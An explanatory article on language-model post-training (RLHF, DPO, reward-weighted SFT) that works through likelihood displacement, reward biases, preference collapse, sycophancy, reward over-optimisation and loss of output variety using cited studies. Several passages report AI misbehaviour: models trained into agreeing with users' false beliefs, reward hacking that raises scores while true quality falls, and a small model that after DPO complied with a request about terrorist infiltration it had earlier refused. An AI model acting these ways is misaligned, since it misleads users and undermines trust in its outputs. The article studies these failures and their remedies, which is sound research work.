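Fan shows how little information a training run can receive. For 99.2% of the mathematics problems, all the answers sampled from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, earned the same reward, so there was no basis for preferring one to another. Starting from the same weights, Fan turned off the model's long reasoning mode and doubled the limit on answer length to 2,048 tokens, which cut the share to 60%. The formula gives a well-defined optimum in both cases, but the first set-up had almost no way of moving towards it.

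SFT can also be used to train towards the same optimum. In reward-weighted SFT, the developer samples replies from the reference model and weights each by exp(reward/β) in the SFT loss. In the pet example, the weighted shares of the data are 0.494, 0.247, 0.123 and 0.136 at β = 1, and SFT trains the model to match these shares. Fan shows that this method minimises the forward KL, KL(p*, p), while the last line of the derivation above shows that the RLHF objective minimises the reverse KL, KL(p, p*). If a model could represent the optimum perfectly, both methods would reach it. A real model usually can't, so the two methods may produce different approximations.

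Fan's experiments support this distinction between where training ends up and how it gets there. Two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, changed the last two layers of the model in almost identical directions when the samples came from close to the reference model. Reward-weighted SFT changed them in a clearly different direction. But final performance was similar in a test with equal training budgets. The model trained with a reward-weighted method solved 106 of 256 mathematics problems, compared with 100 for ordinary SFT, 97 for GRPO and 83 for the untrained model. The differences between the three training methods are too small to rank them.

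Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still use the penalty as of 2026, but many reasoning models trained with RLVR, including Mistral's Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1, do not. Their training runs are longer, and a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so developers have less reason to limit how far the model changes.

When beta is zero, the objective no longer has a unique optimum. Any distribution over correct answers earns the full reward, including one that always gives the same correct solution, so the objective does not preserve the relative probabilities of correct answers. Models trained this way may still stay fairly close to where they started, because training begins there, uses the model's own samples and often limits the size of each update.

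### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to aim at the same optimum without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. They rearranged the formula for p* to express the reward in terms of probabilities:

reward = β × ln( p* / q ) + β × ln Z

Z is the sum over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it for a real model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both replies to a prompt. It therefore cancels. Using the model in training in place of p* gives the DPO loss:

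loss = −ln σ( β × ln( p(chosen) / q(chosen) ) − β × ln( p(rejected) / q(rejected) ) )

This loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with β × ln(p/q) in place of the reward. The language model's change in probability thus acts as an implicit reward. At the start of training, p equals q for both replies, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Each step pushes the chosen reply's probability up and the rejected reply's down, with a larger push for pairs in which the rejected reply has the higher implicit reward.

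In the pet example, if people prefer "cat" to the non-answer 73% of the time, the average loss on that pair is lowest when β times the difference in log ratios is 1. At β = 1, the probability of "cat" relative to the non-answer must rise by a factor of 2.72. People split evenly between "dog" and "cat", so the ratio of those two probabilities must stay the same. With enough comparisons to cover all four replies, only the distribution in the table meets these conditions.

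Real datasets seldom repeat a comparison often enough to show a preference rate. If a pair appears only once, with "cat" as the winner, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum. Beta then slows the gap's growth but does not limit its size. Identity preference optimisation, a variant of DPO, changes the loss to reduce this overfitting.

DPO takes less compute and is easier to run than reinforcement learning, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that used it or a variant. When both methods are trained on the same data, DPO tends to perform slightly worse. One likely reason is that DPO often trains on replies from other models, so its preference data may provide little information about the replies that the model being trained would write.

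### When the preferred reply becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even if both replies become less likely. Suppose the only comparisons are between "cat" and the non-answer. At β = 1, the optimum gives them probabilities of 0.247 and 0.136. A model that gave them 0.050 and 0.028, and split the remaining 0.922 between "dog" and "rabbit", would have almost the same loss. In a real model, the freed probability could go to any reply that isn't in the dataset, including bad ones.

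Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *ACPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards while training a model that handles images and text. With standard DPO, the preferred reply's reward rose briefly and then fell steadily, and the rejected reply's reward also fell.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to the derivation of the DPO loss. They show that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes in probability only for replies in the dataset. Each of these replies adds p × ln(p/q) to the penalty, where p is its probability under the trained model and q its probability under the reference model. This term is lowest when p is 1/e of q, or about 37%, rather than when p equals q. In a full KL divergence, the terms for all other replies would offset this reduction in the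 penalty, but this objective omits them. The paper proves that the objective's optimum cuts both the preferred and the rejected reply to at most 1/e of their reference probability, provided that some reply outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. That condition is easy to meet because most datasets have only two replies per prompt. The DPO loss therefore does not prevent the preferred reply from losing probability, although an actual training run may not reach this optimum.

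Displacement seems more likely when the two replies are similar. If they share most of their wording, lowering the probability of one tends to lower that of the other, through the same spillover that Ren and Sutherland analysed for SFT. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests this as a possible cause, and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that the problem is worse for similar replies.

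Whether a fall in the preferred reply's probability is harmful depends on where that probability goes. The preferred reply is one exact text, often from another model, and the probability it loses may move to a better answer in different words. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a harmful case from work by Razin and colleagues. Gemma-2B-it, a small model from Google, at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. After DPO, it complied, because training had moved probability away from refusals. Lambert says the practical effect of displacement is not well known in general, but that it may help explain why methods that train on fresh samples can outperform DPO.

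One remedy adds an SFT term for the preferred reply to the loss, so that lowering the reply's probability directly increases the loss. Pipano and colleagues instead replace the KL penalty with one whose terms are smallest when a reply's probability is unchanged. In their method, SquaredPO, the effective beta rises as a reply becomes less likely, doubling when its probability falls to half the reference value. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and found that SquaredPO reduced displacement while performing about as well as DPO.

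## Biases in the reward: familiar, long and agreeable answers

In the pet example, people liked the three pets equally, so the optimum kept their relative probabilities the same. In real comparisons, people slightly prefer familiar, longer or more agreeable answers, and training can greatly amplify these preferences. Suppose people choose a padded answer over a short one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. The reweighting formula then multiplies the ratio of the padded answer's probability to the short one's by 1.2 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.05.

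### Typicality bias

People tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major reason why post-trained models repeat themselves. They model the reward as:

reward = quality + α × ln q

Here q is the reply's probability under the reference model and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives:

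p* = q × exp( (quality + α × ln q) / β ) / Z = q^(1 + α/β) × exp( quality / β ) / Z

The second step uses the fact that exp((α/β) × ln q) equals q^(α/β). Any positive α therefore raises the reference distribution to a power above 1. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the ratio of "dog" to "cat" to "rabbit" goes from 4:2:1 to 16:4:1. Among answers that name a pet, the shares become 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. At β = 1, the non-answer happens to have the same share as without the bias, 13.6%.

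Among equally good replies, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Raising the temperature only partly corrects it, because doing so also weakens the preference for better replies. If each reply were a single token, a temperature of 2 would restore the 4:2:1 ratio but raise the probability of the non-answer from 14% to 21%.

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and calculated each reply's average log-probability per token under two base models. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, with standard errors of about 0.07. For each standard deviation by which the replies differed in log-probability, the odds that the more typical one got the higher helpfulness rating rose by 42–47%. At β = 0.1,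 a reward gap equivalent to the 42% increase would multiply the more typical reply's probability, relative to the other's, by about 33.

These estimates may overstate the bias, because two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clearer reply may also be more probable. The value 0.57 also cannot be used directly in the exponent above, because it applies to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole reply. If the bias is real, collecting more comparisons will not remove it, because, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it.

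### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A model that always gives its most typical reply will repeat the same joke when asked for one, but its most typical list of five contains different jokes.

In tests on several commercial and open models, this roughly doubled a score for variety of meaning in poems (from 11% to 22%) and jokes (from 30% to 63%), and raised it from 22% to 35% in stories. The effect on quality varied. With GPT-4.1, an AI judge's score for poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7, but a version that asked for the answers over several turns scored 69.6.

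Much of the gain from verbalized sampling comes from asking for a list. Asking for five jokes without probabilities already reached 59%. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, the average was 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. The probabilities made more difference for poems, where the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no general advantage over asking a model to list all the answers it could. On simple questions with up to 50 answers, verbalized sampling covered 90% of the possible answers with Llama 8B, compared with 89% for the plain request. With GPT-4o, it covered 84%, compared with 90%.

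### Preference collapse

A slight preference can also become near-total even if the reward model represents people's choices perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Without a KL penalty, if a 51% majority prefers the first of two replies, the model will give that reply every time.

With a penalty, the result depends on β and on the reference model. If the two replies start out equally likely, the formula gives the first a probability of 51% at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. If the reference model instead gives the first reply 99% of the time and 70% of people prefer the second, the trained model at β = 1 still gives the first about 98% of the time. The penalty therefore keeps a minority view in the output only if the reference model already expresses it reasonably often.

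Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for the entropy of the model's own replies. At the optimum, each reply's probability is proportional to exp(reward), so the model's choice between two replies matches people's choices. But this gives some probability to every string of nonsense, so the version they tested applies the bonus only to replies to which the reference model gives enough probability. This version reduced the KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama 2 7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. In one setting, it also increased the average length of Llama's replies from 131 to 256 tokens.

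This measure compares the probabilities of exact texts, which depend heavily on length, so a lopsided ratio does not always indicate a strong preference. Matching people's preferences is also a questionable goal for arithmetic, because the model would then give a wrong answer as often as people prefer it.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether a model trained to favour one view can still express the opposing view on request. They trained models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always favouring one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. Early in the first epoch of SFT, the models already chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became less able to answer from the opposite side when prompted to. In RLHF and DPO, this loss was greater with a weaker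 KL penalty.

Most of these failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which answer belonged to the requested side. Further training on that identification task alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly kept the model's default view. The main experiments applied strong pressure, a unanimous preference for one side, so they do not show what a 51% majority would do in practice.

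### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied how reward models respond to style. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers, had three people judge each pair, and took the majority judgement. They compared these judgements with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset.

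The reward models preferred the list-like version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Averaged over all five features, their choices differed from the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, because people usually preferred the lists too. A strong preference for a feature therefore does not by itself show that a reward model is wrong.

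The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two replies contained jargon, people chose that reply 54.4% of the time. The reply with jargon may often have been better for other reasons, but a reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

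To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons in which the originally preferred reply beat a version of the rejected reply that had more of the unwanted feature. The reward models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models had not favoured these features more than people did, and the new data made them favour the features too little. The study did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, so it does not show how much the replies would improve.

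Another approach is to subtract an estimated length bonus from the reward. In the example at the start of this section, subtracting 0.2 from the padded answer's reward removes the effect exactly. Subtracting 0.4 would make the short answer, relative to the padded one, 55 times as likely as it was before training, at β = 0.05. The estimate also has to separate padding from useful detail, since both make answers longer.

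A reward for style can affect a model's outputs well beyond the setting where developers apply it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began using goblins and other creatures in its metaphors. Its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage this personality scored outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other outputs for the same task.

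OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, yet during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs as SFT data, which could reinforce the habit in later models. It removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the same habit. For its coding tool Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions.

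### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the reweighting formula to show when training increases sycophancy. The share of agreeing replies rises exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among replies that agree with a user's false belief than among replies that correct it.

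Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreement receives 0.5 more reward than correction. The formula raises the share of agreeing replies to 41% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. In practice, rewards vary among agreeing replies and among correcting ones. When the penalty is strong (high β), the group with the higher average reward grows. At low β, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can make agreement more common even if its average reward is lower.

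The reward gap comes from comparisons between agreeing and correcting replies, but agreeing replies can win most comparisons without getting a higher average reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in average reward equals the average log-odds that the agreeing reply wins. If agreeing replies win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.09, so correcting replies get the higher average reward.

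Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Sampling more replies and keeping the one with the highest reward made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Because the model was told whether to agree or correct, these percentages do not measure how often a chat model would flatter its users in normal use.

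The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of replies that agree with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the advantage and keeps the share of agreeing replies at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty that prevents the increase changes the RLHF optimum as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. They did not test it in training, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when used to choose the best of several replies. Such penalties need a reliable detector of agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes as it does the reward model's.

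Using another AI model as the judge may not help either. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI evaluators preferred the more flattering version in about 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the reward model's score but lowers the quality that the score is supposed to measure. Suppose the pet model can also reply with a long compliment that names no pet, and that this reply has a probability of 0.001, taken from the non-answer. The reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 2, compared with 1 for each pet and 0 for the non-answer. The table shows how the optimum changes as the penalty gets weaker.

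| β | KL(tuned, base), nats | Average reward | Replies naming a pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 0 | 0.70 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 1.17 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 6.57 | 1.97 | 3% |

At first, moving probability away from the non-answer improves both reward and true quality. Later, the compliment becomes the most likely reply because it has the highest reward, even though the base model almost never gave it.

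Gao and colleagues studied this in 2022 with a large reward model standing in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the large model's score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levelled off or fell beyond some point.

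The square root follows from the reweighting formula if rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Multiplying that distribution by exp(reward/β) raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats. If K is this divergence, the gain equals σ × √(2K), so doubling the gain quadruples the divergence.

Aouad and colleagues show that the amount of preference data sets a second limit. In their model, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of either K or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, along with smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. If data is the limit, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons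 would raise the achievable gain by only about 25%. The KL divergence that developers can safely allow also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

True quality may never improve, even at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning with a reward for surface features, the average reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. A reward model that overrates every reply by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example to argue that the harm depends on whether the errors favour the replies that training makes more common.

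According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the problem occurs not only with RLHF but also with DPO and with choosing the best of several samples, and it can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete. Repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the problem down, but each round helps less than the last.

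## Why post-trained models give less varied answers

Post-training usually makes a model's replies to the same prompt more alike. Researchers call a large loss of variety "diversity collapse". One cause is typicality bias, people's preference for familiar text. But variety can collapse even when the rewards are accurate and training works perfectly, because the objective itself often favours a narrow output distribution.

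### When the optimum is narrow

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the reweighting formula to work out how varied a model's answers would be if training reached its optimum exactly. The table applies this argument to the pet example at β = 0.05. The non-answer has a reward of 0, so its probability falls to almost zero in every case.

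| Reply | Base | Every pet earns 1 | "Dog" earns 1.1 | "Rabbit" earns 1.1 | "Dog" earns 1.1, rewards rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| cat | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| rabbit | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| non-answer | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With β = 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of a reply's probability to the others' by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. If "dog" has that advantage, it gets 91% of the probability. If "rabbit" has it instead, "rabbit" becomes more likely than "dog", although the base model gives it only a quarter as often. The two would be equally likely if "rabbit" earned β × ln 4, or about 0.07, more reward than "dog". GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β, and at that value an advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about 10^43.

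They also point to a second cause, which is that correct answers usually earn the same reward in RLVR. Equal rewards preserve the ratios between their probabilities in the base model at any β, so this only explains why training does not make correct answers more varied. For correct answers to become less varied than in the base model, their rewards must differ or the training process itself must reduce the variety.

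### Rescaling the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the optimum gives all good replies the same probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good reply and picks as an anchor the good reply that is most probable under the reference model. Every good reply then earns:

new reward = anchor's reward + β × ln( q(anchor) / q(reply) )

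Here q is the probability under the reference model. With a threshold of 1, "dog" is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.1, while "cat" gets 1.135 and "rabbit" 1.169. The bonuses exactly cancel the reference model's preference for "dog", so each pet gets a third of the probability.

The method also ignores the 0.1 by which "dog" was better, since it treats everything above the threshold as equally good. Its results therefore depend more on the choice of threshold and on the reward model. If the reward model mistakenly scores a strange reply above the threshold, and the reference model almost never gives that reply, it gets the largest bonus.

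In one test, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output 1 or 2 at random, with equal reward for either. With ordinary rewards, all runs except one ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

The gains were smaller on open-ended chat prompts. A standard algorithm produced an average of 3.9 distinct answers, while two versions of MARA produced 4.1 and 4.6, each with a standard error of about 0.25. MARA improved scores from a separate reward model but did not improve a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning. In a search for drug molecules, MARA found roughly 4–12% more high-scoring molecules than the usual method.

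### Common answers grow faster

The experiment with 1 and 2 produced more collapse than the formula predicts. Both numbers received the same reward, so the optimal policy would have kept the base model's ratio between them, but in nearly every run the model stopped producing one of them.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a likely explanation. They study idealised training on reward alone, in which each answer has its own score. The logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities then changes at this rate:

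rate of change of ln( p(A) / p(B) ) = p(A) × advantage(A) − p(B) × advantage(B)

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the model's current average reward. When two answers have the same positive advantage, training increases the probability of the more common one faster, as in the training step worked out earlier. This widens its lead, so its probability grows faster still.

The effect can be large even when every pet answer gets a reward of exactly 1. If we start from the base model and follow this equation until the non-answer's probability falls to 1%, "dog" reaches about 81%, "cat" 13% and "rabbit" 5%. The change then slows because the average reward is close to 1 and no answer has much advantage left. A weak KL penalty may restore the 4:2:1 ratio too slowly to matter in a real training run.

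To correct this, Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the share of samples that gave that answer. If 8 of 16 samples are "dog" and one is "rabbit", and both answers earn a reward of 1, the reward becomes 2 for "dog" and 16 for "rabbit". Training then settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward. On a simple grid with four equally good regions, the standard algorithm GRPO ended up in one region, while the corrected version covered all four. The method requires a way to tell when two outputs are the same answer, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays because every sample is worded differently.

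Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, instead blame the reverse KL, which they say makes training settle on the first good solution it finds. Their method, DMPO, adds a term to GRPO's loss. This term compares the model's relative probabilities for a group of sampled answers with target shares based on reward. On hard optimisation problems such as planning routes, DMPO raised the score from 40.1% to 43.9%, where the score measures how close solutions come to near-optimal ones.

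GX-Chen and colleagues disagree about the cause. The direction of the KL divergence matters most when a model is too simple to represent its target, but they argue that large models are flexible enough for either direction to lead to much the same distribution. DMPO's results don't show who is right, because its added term leaves the reference model's probabilities out of the target and uses squared error instead of the forward KL. *SAGE* instead adjusts the reference distribution to encourage less common reasoning paths where the model is uncertain.

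### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

These arguments concern reinforcement learning and its target, but a deployed model has usually also been through SFT and DPO. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the effect of each stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They could compare the stages because the institute released the model after each one.

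The study covers 13 models with 7 billion parameters, all from the same base model and in three lines:

- **Think** produces written reasoning before its answer. Its SFT data was about 2.3 million worked examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs followed, and then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, without a KL penalty.
- **Instruct** answers directly. Its SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning. It then went through DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of reinforcement learning as Think.
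- **RL-Zero** skips SFT and DPO. Its six models each went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about values, and measured the replies' variety in four ways. The first measure counts distinct word sequences, adjusted for length. The second represents each reply's meaning as a vector and averages the distances between pairs. The third uses a classifier to detect contradictions between replies. The fourth, the Vendi score, gives an effective number of different replies, which ranges from 1 when all the replies are identical to 16 when they have nothing in common. It uses the same vectors as the second measure, so the two are not independent.

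The table shows how much of the base model's variety of meaning remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

The Think model lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT. The Instruct model had lost 38% by the end of SFT and lost another 23% at DPO. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, so this second round of SFT raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. The new examples came from more sources, which fits the earlier result that SFT copies the spread of its data.

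Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determines when variety disappears, and they advise developers who value variety to avoid relying on one or two teacher models. The advice is plausible, but the study did not vary the number of teachers while keeping everything else fixed. The two model lines also differ in their starting points and in whether the examples include reasoning. DPO may have removed less variety from Think because less remained.

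Many of the RL-Zero models behind the 93% figure kept their variety partly because they changed little. The RL-Zero models solved 50–61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One exception, a model that trained for longer on code, improved from 1.6% to 66.5% on a set of programming problems. Its programs were as varied overall as the base model's, but its correct programs were less varied than the base model's correct ones.

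Most of the lost variety was in meaning rather than wording. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while the variety of word sequences stayed the same or rose on many tasks, so a measure based only on words would have missed the drop.

The researchers also tested whether writing out the reasoning causes the collapse, by making the Think models answer without it. They report that this did not restore variety, though results differed between tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, the distance between replies rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. But an AI judge preferred 12.5% of these summaries to human-written ones, down from 38%, so some of the extra variety probably came from worse summaries.

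### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

If a base model gets a sum wrong in ten different ways, training that removes all ten errors lowers variety and improves the model. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, using six tasks with checkable answers. They measured variety among all 16 replies and among only the correct ones, then calculated how much of the overall fall remained among the correct ones.

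On IFEval, which tests whether replies follow instructions about format, 83% of the fall in variety remained when only correct replies were counted. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics and 38% for MBPP, a set of short programming problems. It was below 10% for HumanEval, another programming test, where most of the base model's variety came from programs that failed. The benefit of less variety therefore differs greatly between tasks, even between two tests of programming.

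Narrowing among correct answers may not matter when someone asks a question once, but it matters more when they sample many answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, this method raised the base model's score from 56% to 80%, but it raised Think's by only 0.4 percentage points, because Think was already right 93% of the time and its answers were nearly identical.

The conflict between variety and judged quality is clearest in stories. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt had an effective number of 6.9, compared with about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. Yet GPT-4.1-mini, as judge, preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons.

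Both results can be true because the judge compares one story with another and never sees the other fifteen. A story about a lighthouse keeper may be the better of two, but the judge cannot tell that the model writes about lighthouse keepers all the time. Preference data usually also compares individual replies, so training on it does not penalise repetition across replies.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

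In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 separate requests. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave the correct probabilities.

The same thing happened across five tasks. Matching the target distribution would have required moving an average of 43–52% of the probability with eight prompts that asked for one sample at a time, but 3% with two prompts that asked for the whole distribution. When asked for a random whole number, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of its replies for the range 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of its replies for the range 1 to 10.

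A model that always gives the same reply can still describe a distribution perfectly, because only one description is correct. Sampling from the distribution is harder in this respect, because the model has to divide its probability among several replies in the right proportions. Verbalized sampling uses this difference by prompting the model to list several answers with their probabilities.

Jang and colleagues found that post-training makes models worse at sampling from a target distribution. In three model families, the average mismatch with the target was 19–20% for the base models and 34–54% for the post-trained versions. The base models were not good samplers either. In one family, post-training improved results on a 70/30 choice. In OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, the mismatch grew at every stage, from 24% in the base model to 32% after SFT, 41% after DPO and 44%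 after RLVR.

Two further tests suggest that training on instructions is responsible, rather than further training in general. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was further pretrained on a large amount of non-instruction text, sampled slightly better than its base model. The researchers also added the weight changes from SFT to OLMo 2's base model at different scales. The mismatch was 32% with the full changes and 41% with 1.25 times the changes.

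This matters for studies that use language models in place of survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of different people and had it answer public opinion surveys as each of them. When they asked the same simulated person a question 50 times, all 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases. The combined answers of 100 simulated people had a 46% mismatch with the real survey results, compared with 22% when GPT-4o estimated the results directly. Changing the wording of the question and the order of the options reduced the 46% mismatch by about a fifth.

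This failure can be corrected. In the experiments by Skobelev and colleagues described earlier, SFT on many people's answers to each question made small models' answers roughly as varied as those of human respondents. Most post-training data doesn't include many people's answers to the same question.

### When the default resists instructions

Users can't always get around a narrow default by asking for something else. As the previous section described, Dierking and colleagues found that models trained to favour one side of a cultural difference gradually lost the ability to answer from the other side. On multiple-choice questions, models that had lost this ability chose the favoured answer whichever side the prompt asked for.

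Dierking and colleagues left all questions about work and family out of the training data, but the models still came to favour the trained side on those topics. They also favoured it in free-text answers, although the training used only multiple-choice questions. The models' ability to argue for the other side in free text lasted longer than their ability to choose that side's multiple-choice answers, but it also declined with further training.

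GPT-4o could still describe distributions that it failed to sample from, so a user could get the information with a different prompt. Rewording the prompt is less likely to help when a model can no longer recognise the other side's answer, which often happened in these experiments.

### Why raising the temperature does not restore variety

Raising the temperature flattens a model's probabilities, but after post-training the differences between them are often too large for this to make answers much more varied. Jang and colleagues found that the logits of GPT-4o's top two options differed by 3.75 to more than 16 nats. A gap of 14 nats means odds of about 1.2 million to 1, which OpenAI's maximum temperature of 2 would reduce to about 1,100 to 1.

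Getting a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature of about 17. At that setting, a token 20 nats below the top one would have about 31% of the top token's probability. A vocabulary contains many thousands of such tokens, so the output would be mostly nonsense.

Raising the temperature also cannot undo the specific changes training made. Suppose the pet model gives "dog" 91%, "cat" 6% and "rabbit" 3%, as it did when "dog" earned 1.1. A temperature of about 2.4 would make "dog" four times as likely as "rabbit" again, but it would also make "dog" three times as likely as "cat", compared with twice as likely in the base model. The ratios don't both return to their old values because training favoured only "dog", while temperature shrinks every difference in log-probability by the same factor, including the one between "cat" and "rabbit" that was there before training.

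Differences in sampling settings do not explain the Olmo 3 results either. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended temperature is 1.0. The lower temperature reduced the base model's variety of meaning by only 11%, compared with the 62% lost in Think's SFT.

### Elias and the lighthouse

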